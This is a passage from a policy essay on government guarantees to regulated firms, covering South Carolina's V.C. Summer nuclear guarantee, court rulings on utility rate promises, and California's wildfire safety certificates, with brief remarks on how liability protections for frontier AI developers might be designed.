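The exception is harder to interpret. Utilities building reactors may have feared punishment because they had made the same mistakes as their neighbors. Or they may have feared a commission that wanted to cut bills at investors' expense, since they had the most money tied up in unfinished plants and were the easiest targets. Either fear would produce the same fall in investment. The comparison could also miss some of the damage. A utility with a duty to serve cannot stop building altogether, and if a disallowance in one state alarmed investors everywhere,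 utilities in that state would not stand out.

According to Kirkland's *Developing Nuclear Energy with Advanced Cost Recovery*, American companies started no nuclear plants between 1978 and 2008 because of accidents, rising construction costs and competing energy sources. The halt began before the largest disallowances, so they cannot have caused it. But utilities that remembered the 1980s had good reason to ask for a firmer promise before starting new plants.

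### South Carolina's guarantee

South Carolina's Base Load Review Act of 2007, which utility attorneys drafted, applied to large new coal and nuclear plants. Utilities ordinarily waited until a plant was running to charge customers for it. The Act let them raise rates and earn a return on their spending during construction, which made the plants easier to finance.

The Act also moved the test of prudence to before major construction, when the state's Public Service Commission would review the whole project once. Its approval would be final. After that, the law treated the plant's costs as prudent and the plant as used and useful, even before it was built. This protection lasted as long as the utility was building within the approved schedule and cost estimate. If the utility abandoned the plant, it could still recover its capital costs by proving that abandoning it was prudent.

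South Carolina Electric & Gas (SCE&G) used the Act to build two reactors at its V.C. Summer site with the state-owned utility Santee Cooper. A 2018 federal court order on the Caselaw Access Project sets out the dates and sums. SCE&G applied in May 2008, giving a cost of $6.3 billion and completion dates of April 2016 and January 2019. The commission approved the application in March 2009. Over the following years it granted nine rate increases totaling $445 million a year, almost 9 percent of the roughly $5 billion SCE&G eventually invested.

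The first reactor's completion date slipped to 2022 and the second's to 2024. Westinghouse, which was designing and building them, went bankrupt in March 2017, and on July 31 SCE&G announced that it would stop work. By then the two utilities had spent around $9 billion and the estimated total cost had risen by 75 percent, according to Kirkland. By the following summer, SCE&G's customers had paid about $2 billion toward the reactors, which had produced no electricity.

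### How the guarantee weakened control of costs

SCE&G was in roughly the position described in the table's first row. It could expect to recover its spending if it finished the reactors, and probably even if it didn't. In the meantime, its revenue rose as it spent more. It had some reason to avoid delay, since the protection depended on the approved schedule and valuable tax credits depended on finishing by 2020. But the Act let it ask the commission for a new schedule and a higher cost estimate, and the commission had to agree unless the changes resulted from the utility's imprudence.

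The Sierra Club, an environmental organization, and a group of industrial customers challenged one of these revisions, arguing that the commission should ask whether the project as a whole still made sense. The state's highest court rejected the argument because the Act was meant to spare utilities from defending the same project repeatedly. Kirkland, who supports nuclear power, regards this as a central defect and wants outside auditors to review the whole project regularly. Under the ordinary prudence test, a commission could have asked every few years whether a sensible company would still be building.

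Weak supervision made this worse. The state's Office of Regulatory Staff, which represented the public in these cases, received quarterly reports and could inspect the utility's books. Kirkland argues that the Office had ample grounds to intervene and should have done so much earlier. Utilities, including SCE&G's parent company SCANA, gave lavish dinners for members of the legislative committee that oversaw both the Office and the commission. The dinners make regulatory capture more plausible, though they don't prove it.

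Regulators also lacked accurate information. Bechtel, an engineering company, had audited the project and found unfinished blueprints, disorganized warehouses and ineffective oversight. The public saw its report only after the governor forced Santee Cooper to release it. The committee version of the South Carolina General Assembly's *Bill 4375* (2018) accused the project's managers of withholding material information and intentionally misleading regulators. Legislators had reason to shift blame for a law they had passed, but federal courts later convicted former executives of fraud.

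Much of the extra cost in South Carolina probably came from an untried design and a failing contractor rather than from the guarantee. Georgia Power hired the same contractor to build two reactors of the same design at Plant Vogtle. A 2009 Georgia law let the company charge customers for financing costs during construction, but did not specify what would happen if it abandoned the plant. The project still overran badly, and reactors that Georgia Power had expected to finish in 2016 and 2017 entered service in 2023 and 2024. The guarantee better explains why South Carolina kept approving increases for so long without asking whether its reactors were worth finishing.

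There was a similar lack of pressure in Florida. Duke Energy spent about $1 billion on plans for two reactors in Levy County and ended the project in 2013 without building either. Kirkland cites reports that the company stood to profit whether or not it built the plant, because Florida also let utilities recover costs in advance.

### How the promise came apart

In January 2018 SCE&G asked for permission to collect up to another $5 billion from customers over 20 years. The request was part of a joint application with Dominion Energy, a Virginia company that had agreed to buy SCANA. At the time the average customer was paying about $27 a month for the reactors, or 18 percent of the bill, according to the Charleston City Paper. One customer told a rate hearing that she kept her water heater turned off and could not afford to run her air conditioner.

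The first response in the legislature was a committee bill that would have removed every charge for the project and applied the used-and-useful test to money SCE&G had already spent. It would also have let regulators presume imprudence whenever costs reached 120 percent of the original estimate. Its drafters evidently expected a constitutional challenge, because they included a second set of rules to apply if a court struck down the first.

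Dominion tried to dissuade legislators from passing a rate cut. Farrell (2018), in *Statement by Thomas F Farrell II Dominion Energy Chairman President CEO*, accused them of risking $1.3 billion in cash payments that his company had offered to customers, about $1,000 for a typical household. The warning had little effect. A companion resolution, which delayed the commission's decision on the merger, passed 41–0 in the Senate and 115–0 in the House (South Carolina General Assembly, 2018). The governor vetoed the main bill because he wanted to remove the nuclear charge entirely, and legislators overrode him on June 28.

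The final law was milder than the committee's draft. It repealed the Base Load Review Act for future projects and ordered the commission to cut SCE&G's rates until it decided the case. The South Carolina Legislature's *Determination of Electricity Rates* lists the six increases that the commission had granted from 2011 to 2016 and now had to remove. Bills fell by 14.8 percent, and the monthly charge for the reactors dropped to about $5. SCE&G also had to return $120 million it had collected since April, and stood to lose another $30 million a month.

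The law also affected what SCE&G could ultimately recover by defining prudence as "a high standard of caution, care, and diligence" and making utilities answerable for their contractors' mistakes. These definitions applied to cases already before the commission, so SCE&G, which had spent its money under a statute that left prudence undefined, would now have to meet a stricter test.

The law was partly a justified penalty and partly a change of terms. It changed the test after the money had been spent, which looks like hold-up. But the original promise had protected only prudent decisions by a company that kept to its approved plans, and there was good evidence that SCE&G's managers had deceived the people who approved those plans. It would have been cleaner to let the commission judge the fraud under the old definition.

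The promise was politically weak from the start. It benefited one company, while hundreds of thousands of households could see the cost on their monthly bills. They tolerated the charge while they expected a power plant in return. Once they stopped expecting one, a legislator who defended the guarantee would have had to tell voters to pay for two unfinished buildings. South Carolina also lacked one of the restraints that Levy and Spiller thought investors needed, because the legislature could repeal the guarantee by an ordinary vote.

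### What the courts said, and who paid

SCE&G sued the day after the veto override. It argued that the state had taken its property without compensation, denied it due process, and passed a law to punish a single company. In August 2018 a federal judge refused to suspend the rate cut. Her order (available in the Caselaw Access Project) is a preliminary ruling on whether SCE&G was likely to win, but it shows that a statutory guarantee may give a company little protection in court.

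To claim a denial of due process, SCE&G first had to show that it had a property right in the higher rates. The judge doubted that it did. The Act protected the company's costs "so long as" it was building the plant on schedule and within budget, and SCE&G had stopped building. It could recover the costs of abandonment only after proving to the commission that it had been prudent, which it had not done. The Act also did not limit the legislature's own power over utility rates.

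The claim that the state had taken SCE&G's property came too early, because the commission had not yet set a final rate and the company had not sought compensation in the state's courts. On the objection that the law punished a single company, the judge reasoned that a law about the Act's effects could reasonably apply to SCE&G alone, because no other utility had ever used the Act to raise rates. An appeals court also declined to stop the rate cut, according to the South Carolina Attorney General's *Attorney General Alan Wilson announces another victory for SCE&G ratepayers* (2018).

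No court reached a final decision, because the company settled with its customers that November. In December the commission approved the merger on related terms. SCE&G gave up about $2.4 billion of the project's cost and agreed to refund about $2 billion over up to 20 years. Roughly half of the refund came from a payment by Toshiba, which owned Westinghouse and had guaranteed its work. In return, SCE&G could charge customers for about $2.8 billion of the remaining cost over 20 years, even though the reactors have never run. Customers are still paying those charges, so the state kept part of its promise.

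Santee Cooper had no shareholders to absorb its loss. The American Nuclear Society's *SC Nuclear Summit focuses on V.C. Summer* (2025) reports that it passed its debt on to customers. A later settlement gave those customers $520 million, of which Dominion paid $320 million and Santee Cooper $200 million. Since Santee Cooper gets its money from its customers, they funded part of their own compensation. SCANA's former chief executive was sentenced to two years in prison.

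Brookfield Asset Management, a large investment company, may yet finish the reactors. In December 2025 Santee Cooper approved an agreement for Brookfield to study completing them. If Brookfield goes ahead, it will pay $2.7 billion in cash, and Santee Cooper hopes to own a quarter of the completed units. The Nuclear Company (2026) announced in May that a joint venture it was forming with Brookfield would manage the project. Santee Cooper says Brookfield has since met its first milestones and aims to make a final decision in the first quarter of 2028. The American Nuclear Society expects the sale to take the old debt off customers' bills, but Santee Cooper says only that it would use the money to reduce debt. Customers have no assurance of either until Brookfield commits.

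The state is also approving large new plants again. In June 2026 its commission allowed Dominion and Santee Cooper to build a $5 billion gas plant (Howland 2026, *Dominion Energy, Santee Cooper receive state approval for $5B gas project*). The commission refused the Sierra Club's request for a cap on the cost, which would have set in advance how much of an overrun the companies would have to bear. A future commission will have to decide this after the companies have spent the money.

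### What the Constitution protects

The US Constitution limits how far a state can cut a utility's rates. The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments bar a state from taking private property without just compensation, and the Supreme Court treats unreasonably low rates, which courts call confiscatory, as a taking. The leading modern case, *Duquesne Light v. Barasch* (1989), arose from the cancelled reactors of the previous decade and shows how narrow the protection is.

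In 1980, Duquesne Light, a Pennsylvania utility, and its partner companies cancelled four of the nuclear plants they had planned together. Duquesne had spent about $35 million. An official inquiry found that the companies had acted prudently at every stage, and the state commission let Duquesne recover the money over ten years. But a 1982 state law already barred utilities from charging for plants that were not yet "used and useful", and the state's highest court held that the law covered cancelled plants, so Duquesne could not recover its costs.

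The US Supreme Court ruled against Duquesne. It held that the Constitution protects a utility against an unfair overall result but does not require a state to reimburse every prudent expense. The cancelled plants were about 1.9 percent of Duquesne's rate base, and losing the annual payments would cut its allowed revenue by only 0.4 percent. It could still earn a reasonable return on its business as a whole. The Court also saw nothing wrong with a legislature giving instructions to a utility commission, and the judge in South Carolina quoted it on this point.

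The decision left some room for a claim of hold-up. The Court said it would raise serious constitutional questions if a state made investors bear the losses on bad projects and then arbitrarily switched to a method that denied them the gains on good ones. A single change of method was not enough to prove that a state had done this.

*Duquesne* did not settle how a court would have treated SCE&G. The company's investment was more than a hundred times as large as Duquesne's, and SCE&G claimed that the rate cut threatened its financial stability. If the commission had let it recover nothing, SCE&G might have had a serious case. The new law reduced that risk by letting the commission raise the temporary rate if the Constitution required it, though only to the lowest lawful level. The Constitution can therefore protect an efficient utility's solvency without requiring the state to keep the particular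 deal it offered.

### When the promise is a contract

A firm does better if it can show that the government signed a contract. *United States v. Winstar* (1996) grew out of the collapse of many American savings banks in the early 1980s. Federal regulators lacked the money to pay off the depositors of every failed bank, so they persuaded healthier banks to take over some of the failed ones. In 1981 one of these buyers, Glendale Federal, acquired a Florida bank whose debts exceeded its assets by $734 million.

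The purchase would have left Glendale with less capital than regulators required, so they agreed to let it count the shortfall as an asset, called goodwill, and write it off over up to 40 years. In 1989 Congress ended most of this treatment, which left several banks that had relied on it with too little capital. Regulators seized some of them, but Glendale survived by raising new money.

Glendale and two other companies sued, and seven of the nine justices held that the government had broken its contracts. The government had argued that a regulator cannot promise to stop Congress from changing the law. The leading opinion accepted that Congress must stay free to legislate, but found that the contracts left it free to do so and only required the government to pay for the loss if the rules changed. The justices found this reading sensible because no bank would have bought a deeply insolvent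 rival if the next Congress could make the buyer insolvent too.

This approach separates a government's promise to a regulated firm that the rules will stay the same from a promise of money if they change. Courts are very reluctant to find the first kind of promise, but they enforce the second more readily. A government that promises money can still correct a bad rule, but it has to take into account the cost to the firm that relied on it.

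Winning can still take a long time. The trial court awarded Glendale about $909 million in 1999, but an appeals court rejected that calculation. The bank's final award, about $381 million, came in 2004, 15 years after Congress changed the law.

### Is there a regulatory contract?

Most utilities have no document like Glendale's, but J. Gregory Sidak and Daniel Spulber argued in *Deregulatory Takings and the Regulatory Contract* (1997) that these utilities still have a contract. At the time, Congress and many states were opening telephone and electricity markets to competition. Utilities had built expensive plants when their customers were captive, and now expected to lose those customers to cheaper rivals. The industry called the investments it could no longer recover "stranded costs."

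Sidak and Spulber argue that the regulatory compact has the usual elements of a contract. The state makes an offer, the utility accepts it by investing heavily, and franchises, permits and rate orders record the terms. In their view, if the state lets in competitors while the utility is still recovering its investment, the state has broken the contract and owes damages equal to what the utility would have earned under the old arrangement, less what it can earn in competition. They argue that the change could also be a taking of property.

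They also argue that having to pay damages makes the state consider the utility's loss before it opens the market. Suppose a utility would have earned $11 billion from its plants under the old rules and will earn $7 billion in a competitive market. The damages are $4 billion. If competition is worth $6 billion to customers, the state can tax them to pay the utility and leave them $2 billion better off. If it is worth only $3 billion, customers would be $1 billion worse off after paying the damages, so the state should wait. Without damages, the state might open the market in both cases, because it would ignore the utility's loss. Future investors would then demand higher returns.

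Critics such as the Harvard Environmental Policy Initiative deny that the contract exists. A commission sets rates under a statute, and the legislature that passed the statute can usually amend it. Utility shareholders also receive a higher return than holders of government bonds partly because regulation may change, so customers who had to compensate them for such a change would be paying twice for the same risk. V.C. Summer also suggests that a company sure of compensation has less reason to avoid a bad investment.

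The critics' view is closer to how courts have applied the law. In a 1985 case about Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, the Supreme Court said that a statute normally declares a policy and does not create contractual rights unless the legislature clearly intended to bind itself. *Verizon v. FCC* (2002) went more directly against Sidak and Spulber's position. Local telephone companies complained that new rules made them lease their networks to rivals at prices that weren't based on what they had actually spent. The Court replied that nobody had promised them prices based on their past costs.

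Sidak and Spulber's economic argument is stronger than their legal one. Investors respond to the risk that terms will change, whether or not they have a contract. Legislators seem to have understood this in the 1990s. California's 1996 law opening its electricity market, for example, let utilities collect a special charge for their stranded costs. The utilities got much of what Sidak and Spulber thought courts should give them, but they had to bargain for it politically.

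### What makes a promise enforceable

Whether a firm can rely on a government promise depends partly on who made it. An official can bind the government only within the powers the law grants, so a minister's speech or an agency's policy statement will rarely support a lawsuit. In *Home Telephone and Telegraph v. Los Angeles* (1908), the Supreme Court accepted that a state could authorize a city to fix a utility's rates by contract for a reasonable number of years, but it required both the contract and the city's authority to be unmistakably clear. Los Angeles had no such authority, so the company lost.

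The wording must also cover what actually goes wrong. Glendale's agreement covered the exact accounting treatment that Congress later withdrew. SCE&G's guarantee covered a plant that was under construction and on schedule, but gave much weaker protection to one that was neither. The firm must usually have kept its own promises too. A company that obtained a license by hiding test results, for instance, would have a weak claim to the privilege that came with it.

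Finally, the firm needs a court that can order the government to pay. The US government has consented to be sued for breach of contract in a special federal court. States are generally immune from suits for damages in federal court, so a firm must usually sue a state in that state's own courts, to the extent its legislature has consented. Both federal and state courts are more likely to award money than to order a government to restore a privilege.

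The same principles would apply to a license for a frontier developer, and developers have reason to care about them because the US terms for releasing AI models are unstable. If Congress offered protection from liability by statute alone, a later Congress could normally withdraw it for future accidents. A contract could instead promise a fixed payment if the protection ended early. It could also let the regulator add safety conditions at any time without paying the developer, so that the government could respond to newly discovered dangers. The developer would then know which risk it was bearing.

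## Can limited liability buy safety? California's wildfire certificates

A government that wants safety from a private company can offer it protection from liability instead of a guaranteed return. California did this in 2019 with its three large private electric utilities, whose equipment had started several of the worst wildfires in the state's history. A utility that documents certain safety measures receives a certificate. If its equipment later starts a fire, the certificate makes it harder to show that the utility was at fault, and limits what shareholders pay if the utility is found at fault. Victims can still sue for full compensation, so the protection mainly affects how shareholders and customers split the cost.

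### PG&E's fires and bankruptcy

In November 2018 a metal hook broke on a transmission line belonging to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the largest of the three utilities. The live line fell against its steel tower, and molten metal set fire to the brush below. The Camp Fire killed 85 people and destroyed more than 18,000 structures, according to *Senate Bill 254 Information and Recommendations* (2026) by the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which sets the utilities' prices.

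California law made PG&E's position unusually risky financially. The state constitution requires public bodies to compensate owners whose property they damage for public use, and California courts also apply this rule to private utilities. A utility whose equipment starts a fire must therefore pay for the property damage even if it did nothing wrong. No other western state has such a rule. The utility can ask the commission to let it recover the cost from customers, but the commission may refuse if it finds that the utility acted unreasonably.

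Legislators had already tried to keep PG&E solvent. Under a 2018 law, once shareholders had paid as much as the company could afford, utilities could charge customers for some costs of the 2017 fires, even costs the commission had disallowed. The law did not cover the Camp Fire, and PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019. It later agreed to pay victims of several fires $13.5 billion. In 2021 the commission let it borrow $7.5 billion against future charges to customers. Shareholders would have borne those costs under the old rules, according to the California State Assembly's *SB 254* (2025), an analysis of a later wildfire bill.

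By mid-2019 all three utilities had junk credit ratings or were at risk of getting them. A utility with a poor rating pays more interest, and its customers pay that interest through their bills. The state therefore had a financial reason to protect the companies whose safety it wanted to improve.

### What the 2019 law exchanged

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1054 on July 12, 2019. In the findings at the start of *Assembly Bill No. 1054* (2019), the California Legislature wrote that it wanted to protect utilities that were "safe actors" and to encourage investment in safety. It also noted that one major utility was in bankruptcy and on criminal probation, a reference to PG&E.

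The law created a wildfire fund and let the utilities choose how it would work, as Nossaman's *Landmark Legislation Creates New Wildfire Fund* (2019) explains. If shareholders contributed nothing, the fund would only lend a utility the money to pay victims. If they contributed, it would work more like insurance. The utilities chose the second option, and their shareholders agreed to put in $7.5 billion at the start and $300 million a year for ten years. Customers supply another $10.5 billion through a charge of about $2.50 a month that had been due to expire, for a total of $21 billion. The fund covers claims above the first $1 billion or the utility's required insurance, whichever is greater.

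After the fund has paid, the commission decides whether the utility acted reasonably, a standard much like the prudence test for nuclear plants. Normally the utility has to prove that it acted reasonably. If it held a certificate when the fire started, the commission must presume that it did, unless someone else raises "serious doubt".

Suppose a branch touches a wire and starts a fire. A utility without a certificate would have to show that it had trimmed its trees properly. A certified utility would have nothing to prove until an outsider, such as a consumer group, found evidence that it had skipped an inspection. It would then have to dispel the doubt raised by that evidence. Outsiders can therefore overcome the presumption, but they have to find the first evidence in records that mostly belong to the utility.

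A utility must repay the fund only if it acted unreasonably, and then only up to a cap, according to the California Wildfire Fund's *Participating Utility Companies*. The cap is 20 percent of the shareholders' investment in the utility's power lines and related equipment. The Los Angeles Times puts the cap at $5.1 billion for PG&E, $4.3 billion for Southern California Edison and $1.5 billion for San Diego Gas & Electric. A utility loses the cap if it had no valid certificate at the time of the fire, or if it acted with conscious or willful disregard for the rights and safety of others.

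The certificate can therefore save a utility billions of dollars after a large fire. If Edison acted unreasonably and caused a fire that cost the fund $20 billion, Edison would repay $4.3 billion with a certificate and $20 billion without one. If the fire cost the fund $3 billion, Edison would repay $3 billion either way.

The cap also reduces a utility's financial reason to prevent the largest fires. Suppose extra inspections cost $150 million a year and lower the annual chance of a $20 billion fire caused by the utility's unreasonable conduct from 3 percent to 1 percent. The inspections are worth doing because they reduce average damage by $400 million a year. But if shareholders' liability is capped at $4.3 billion, the inspections save them only $86 million a year on average, so they would lose money if they had to pay for the inspections themselves.

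Removing the cap would not make shareholders responsible for all the damage, because they cannot lose more than their company is worth. If they had $10 billion to lose, the inspections would save them $200 million a year on average, which is still more than the cost. Bankruptcy already limited their losses before 2019, and the cap set a lower limit. In practice, customers usually pay for inspections. But if a utility collects the money and doesn't do the work, shareholders may keep the unspent money until the commission next sets prices.

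In exchange, AB 1054 denied shareholders any return on the first $5 billion that the three companies invested in fire safety. Customers still repaid the cost of the equipment and the interest on the debt. The Assembly's analysis estimates that denying the return will save customers as much as $2 billion over the life of the equipment.

### What a utility has to document

Public.Law's *Public Utilities Code section 8389* gives the current requirements for a certificate. The utility must document that it:

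1. has a wildfire mitigation plan that the state has approved;
2. has agreed to follow the recommendations of its latest safety culture assessment;
3. has a safety committee on its board, with members who have relevant experience;
4. ties executives' incentive pay to safety in a way the state has approved;
5. reports to regulators on safety at board level;
6. limits guaranteed pay in new executive contracts and defers part of the rest for at least three years;
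7. is carrying out its mitigation plan, and reports on its progress every quarter.

Most of these requirements concern how the company organizes itself. Only the seventh directly concerns work on the power lines, and the evidence for it comes mainly from the utility's own reports. The state must audit any report it has reason to doubt.

The Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety, a state agency that began as a division of the commission, issues the certificates. By law, the office "shall issue" one to any utility that provides the documents. A certificate lasts 12 months and stays valid after that while the office considers a request for the next one.

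The Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety warns in its *Certificate (Formerly Safety Certification) FAQ* that a certificate does not confirm that the utility has taken every possible step to prevent fires, or even that it is fully complying with its plan. The law also provides no way to revoke a certificate.

This seriously weakens the bargain. The privilege is potentially worth billions of dollars, but a utility with its documents in order has almost no chance of losing it. Utilities therefore have a much stronger incentive to meet the seven requirements than to do safety work that the requirements do not test.

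### What the State Auditor found

The California State Auditor's *Electrical System Safety* (2022) found that the office had issued 2020 certificates to the three utilities despite "serious deficiencies" in all three mitigation plans. None of the plans showed how the utility used its fire-risk estimates to decide where to work, so none could show that the utility was dealing with its most dangerous lines first.

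The office had approved the plans on condition that the utilities correct these problems. But the law on mitigation plans doesn't mention conditional approval, and the office treated its conditional approvals as full ones. All three utilities then submitted corrections that the office found insufficient, but they still received their certificates.

PG&E's case was the most troubling. In October 2020 a monitor appointed by a federal court reported that the company had done most of its extra tree clearing for 2019 in relatively low-risk parts of its fire-prone territory. It had also inspected about 1,000 transmission towers outside high-threat areas but had done none of the enhanced inspections it had planned in the areas of highest threat. The office mentioned these concerns in its letter with PG&E's certificate, which it issued because the company had met the minimum legal requirements.

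The law gave the office no power to refuse a certificate because a utility had failed to carry out an earlier plan. The timetable also made it hard to check whether a utility was following its current plan. In one case the auditor examined, the certificate expired in January 2022, but the office had until that September to decide whether the utility had followed its 2020 plan. By then the utility could have been relying on its next certificate for eight months.

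The auditor also found that the commission was not using its power to fine utilities for violations found in routine audits. Its staff had been able to impose such fines since 2014 but had issued none by November 2021. In 2021, after investigating an incident, the commission fined one utility $2.5 million for nearly 55,000 failures to inspect poles, or about $45 each. Two routine audits in 2020 had found violations of the same rule, more than 200 in one and about 2,400 in the other, but neither led to a fine.

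The official who ran the audits said that penalties do not necessarily improve compliance and that audits seldom find immediate dangers. This is a weak defense, because the commission did fine utilities for similar violations after something had gone wrong. A utility could reasonably conclude that it would not be fined for a missed inspection unless a fire or an injury followed.

Between 2016 and 2020 the commission audited fewer than 70 percent of the districts into which utilities divide their local power lines. The districts it missed included parts of Butte County, where the Camp Fire started. Commission staff said fire investigations had taken up much of their time. The commission generally agreed with the auditor's recommendations.

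### The safety office's reply

In a response printed with the audit, the safety office disputed several of the findings. It argued that legislators meant the certificate to encourage future investment, not to serve as a reward that could be withheld for past failures. The office could address past failures by ordering repairs or referring a utility to the commission for a fine. It also objected that a completed review of a utility's work would be two or three years out of date when the utility applied for a certificate.

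The office added that withholding certificates might damage the utilities' credit and make safety investments more expensive. If it rejected every plan with an imperfect risk model, the utilities would go years without approved plans to follow. In only two years of operation, it had carried out more than 14,000 inspection activities and ordered corrections for more than 500 defects and violations. Before approving PG&E's 2021 plan, it had also made the company revise the plan and explain its new risk model.

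These arguments explain why an agency might hesitate to refuse a certificate, especially when customers need the utility to survive. But they also show that a certificate is weak evidence of a utility's performance. A utility that knows the office cannot hold past failures against it has less reason to finish the work it promised. The office would refer offenders to the commission, but the commission had not been fining utilities for what its own audits found.

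The auditor wanted legislators to require a utility to substantially carry out its most recently assessed plan before it could get a certificate. The office deferred to the legislature, which has not added this condition.

The auditor also recommended a change that the office could have made itself, which was to approve a plan only if the utility had shown that it was prioritizing the areas with the highest fire risk. The office refused, saying that its process already ensured this and that a fixed rule would prevent its experts from using their judgment, according to the California State Auditor's *Report 2021-117 Recommendation 6 Responses*. The auditor replied that the office's own reviews of PG&E and San Diego Gas & Electric contradicted this. The office gave the same answer four times between May 2022 and March 2024, and the auditor recorded that the office would not make the change.

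The auditor had the better argument. The office already required utilities to fix some kinds of problem before it would approve a plan, and its experts could still have judged whether a utility's explanation was good enough.

### Fires and spending since 2019

The utilities have done much safety work under this system. By late 2025 PG&E had buried 1,000 miles of local power lines, San Diego Gas & Electric had buried 300 miles, and Edison had fitted insulated wires on more than 6,000 miles. The companies had also installed thousands of weather stations and cameras, and they now cut the power in dangerous winds.

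Some evidence suggests that this helped. The CPUC calculates that power lines and electrical equipment started about 9 percent of California's wildfires from 2012 to 2021 and about 6 percent from 2022 to 2024. It concludes that the utilities have materially reduced the risk of causing a catastrophe.

The figures are encouraging, but they don't show how much the certificates contributed. The later period covers only three years, and the CPUC acknowledges that weather strongly affects the results. A share can also fall because other causes start more fires. The state introduced the certificates alongside mandatory plans, new inspections and a new agency, and the companies would have had reason to spend more after the Camp Fire anyway.

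Judging by figures in the auditor's report, any improvement took time. In areas the state fire agency is responsible for, electrical power caused an average of 325 fires a year from 2016 to 2018 and 320 a year in 2019 and 2020. The area burned by these fires fell from about 247,000 acres in 2018 to 59,000 in 2020. Then in 2021 PG&E's equipment started the Dixie Fire, which burned 963,000 acres. Because a single fire can do so much damage, a fall in the number of fires is weak evidence that catastrophes have become less likely.

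The work has also been expensive. The CPUC reports that it authorized the three companies to charge customers about $40 billion for wildfire prevention and liability from 2019 to 2024. By the end of 2024, an average PG&E household was paying $31 a month for prevention and $10 for liability, out of a bill of $212. Customers will pay for the buried lines for decades.

The CPUC attributes part of this spending to the rule that utilities must pay for fires even when they are not at fault. It thinks the rule encourages them to spend too much on preventing every possible spark. If so, fear of liability leads utilities to spend on prevention, and limiting their liability should weaken that incentive. The CPUC would welcome a change in the rule because it believes the state could prevent more damage by spending some of the money on managing forests and protecting homes.

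### The Eaton fire

On January 7, 2025, a fire started near Edison's transmission lines above Altadena, a community outside Los Angeles. The Eaton fire killed 19 people and left thousands of families homeless. In August 2026 government investigators concluded that it had begun at a century-old line Edison had not used since 1971 but had left in place. The idle line briefly became live again during high winds and dropped sparks into dry brush.

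Edison had a valid certificate. According to the CPUC, all the state's private utilities had held one continuously since July 2019. The certificate was evidence that Edison had an approved plan, a safety committee and the right kind of pay structure, but not that anyone had made the idle line safe.

Edison may also have neglected lines that were still in use. Citing state documents, the Los Angeles Times reports that the company charged customers for hundreds of millions of dollars of transmission maintenance that it did not do in the four years before the fire. This is a risk when a regulator approves spending in advance and a utility earns no return on maintenance. The newspaper also reports that Edison's parent company raised its top executives' pay for the year of the fire. The law suggests that a utility might cancel all incentive pay after a fatal catastrophe, but does not require it.

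Claims from the fire could reach tens of billions of dollars. Edison says it acted prudently. If the commission agrees, the wildfire fund will cover the company's liabilities. If the commission finds that Edison acted unreasonably, shareholders would normally have to repay no more than $4.3 billion.

They could lose that protection if the fund's administrator found conscious or willful disregard for safety. An investment firm argued in October 2026 that there was evidence of such disregard. The Los Angeles County district attorney is also investigating whether to bring criminal charges. Edison's chief executive, Pedro Pizarro, says he sees no basis for either accusation.

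Nobody yet knows how the presumption of reasonable conduct will work in such a dispute. As of September 2025, only PG&E had qualified for money from the fund, for the Dixie Fire, and it had not asked the commission to rule on its conduct. Investigators' findings about the idle line may be enough to raise serious doubt about Edison's conduct. In that case, the certificate would no longer help Edison on fault but would still limit what it had to repay.

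A state could tie this protection more closely to safety work. The CPUC notes that Utah prevents a finding of negligence only if the utility has a mitigation plan and has completed the work it required at the place where the fire began. But this rule still depends on the quality of the plan, since a utility might complete all the work in a plan that leaves out an idle line. A safe harbor for AI developers could have the same gap if it protected any company that followed a safety framework it had written itself.

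### The request for a permanent cap

The Eaton fire threatened to exhaust the wildfire fund, so legislators passed SB 254 in September 2025. The law created a second account of $18 billion for later fires. Shareholders will contribute half, and customers will contribute the other half by paying an existing monthly charge for another ten years. The law also denied shareholders a return on a further $6 billion of investment in fire safety. If claims from the 2025 fires use up the original fund, a utility may borrow against customers' future bills to pay the remaining claims before the commission decides whether the utility was at fault.

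Public.Law's *Public Utilities Code section 3299.10* shows that SB 254 kept the cap on repayments only as long as the new account exists. Another catastrophe could empty the account and leave shareholders exposed.

In the summer of 2026 Newsom proposed reducing what utilities pay after fires by limiting some payments to survivors, lawyers' fees, and insurers' power to recover their costs from a utility. Insurers, survivors and consumer groups opposed the plan. On August 29 he and legislative leaders announced a much narrower deal, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California lawmakers strike wildfire deal*. The deal offered survivors faster payments, banned private equity firms from investing in wildfire claims, and denied utility chief executives their bonuses in any year when their company caused a fatal fire. It did not substantially change what utilities would owe.

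Two days later, shares in PG&E fell more than 18 percent and shares in Edison's parent fell 24 percent (T&D World's *California Compromise on Wildfire Reform Leaves PG&E, Edison More Exposed*). But the deal never became law, because the Assembly adjourned without voting on the bill (LAist's *Wildfire liability bill dies without a vote on final day of session* (2026)). Both companies' shares rose on the news (Claims Journal's *California Lawmakers Adjourn Without Voting on Wildfire Bill* (2026)).

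The utilities have since asked Newsom to call a special session of the legislature to consider a permanent cap. The cap would use the existing 20 percent formula but continue after the funds ran out. Customers would then pay for all damage above the cap, even when the utility was at fault.

The utilities say this would benefit customers. Investors charge more to lend to a company that one fire could ruin, and a predictable limit would reduce that risk. PG&E's credit rating is still below investment grade. Newsom's administration estimates that each extra percentage point in the utilities' financing costs adds about $5 a month to a customer's bill.

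Critics answer that shareholders would have too little reason to prevent fires if customers paid for most of the damage. Mark Toney, who runs the Utility Reform Network, a consumer group, instead wants to cap what customers pay. The companies' finances also weaken their case for urgent help. They were in no imminent danger and had increased their profits the year before, according to KPBS's *Newsom makes last-minute push to help California utilities facing wildfire bills* (2026).

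The utilities have also put pressure on legislators. PG&E's chief executive, Patti Poppe, told investors that without new protection the company would use cash to buy back its shares, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Utilities threaten action if lawmakers fail to cut their wildfire liability risk* (2026). PG&E has since written to thousands of customers to say that it is deferring $2 billion of spending and may delay their projects next year. The sum is about 3 percent of the $61 billion it planned to invest through 2030. The delay gives PG&E bargaining power, because its customers cannot turn to another company for a connection. A company may also have good reason to invest less when borrowing becomes expensive.

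Whether customers would gain from a permanent cap depends on how often utilities cause very large fires through their own fault. For example, if the cap saved each of a utility's five million customers $5 a month, they would save $300 million a year in total. If the utility then caused a $20 billion fire by acting unreasonably, after the state's funds had run out, a $4.3 billion cap would leave customers to pay the other $15.7 billion, or about 52 years of savings.

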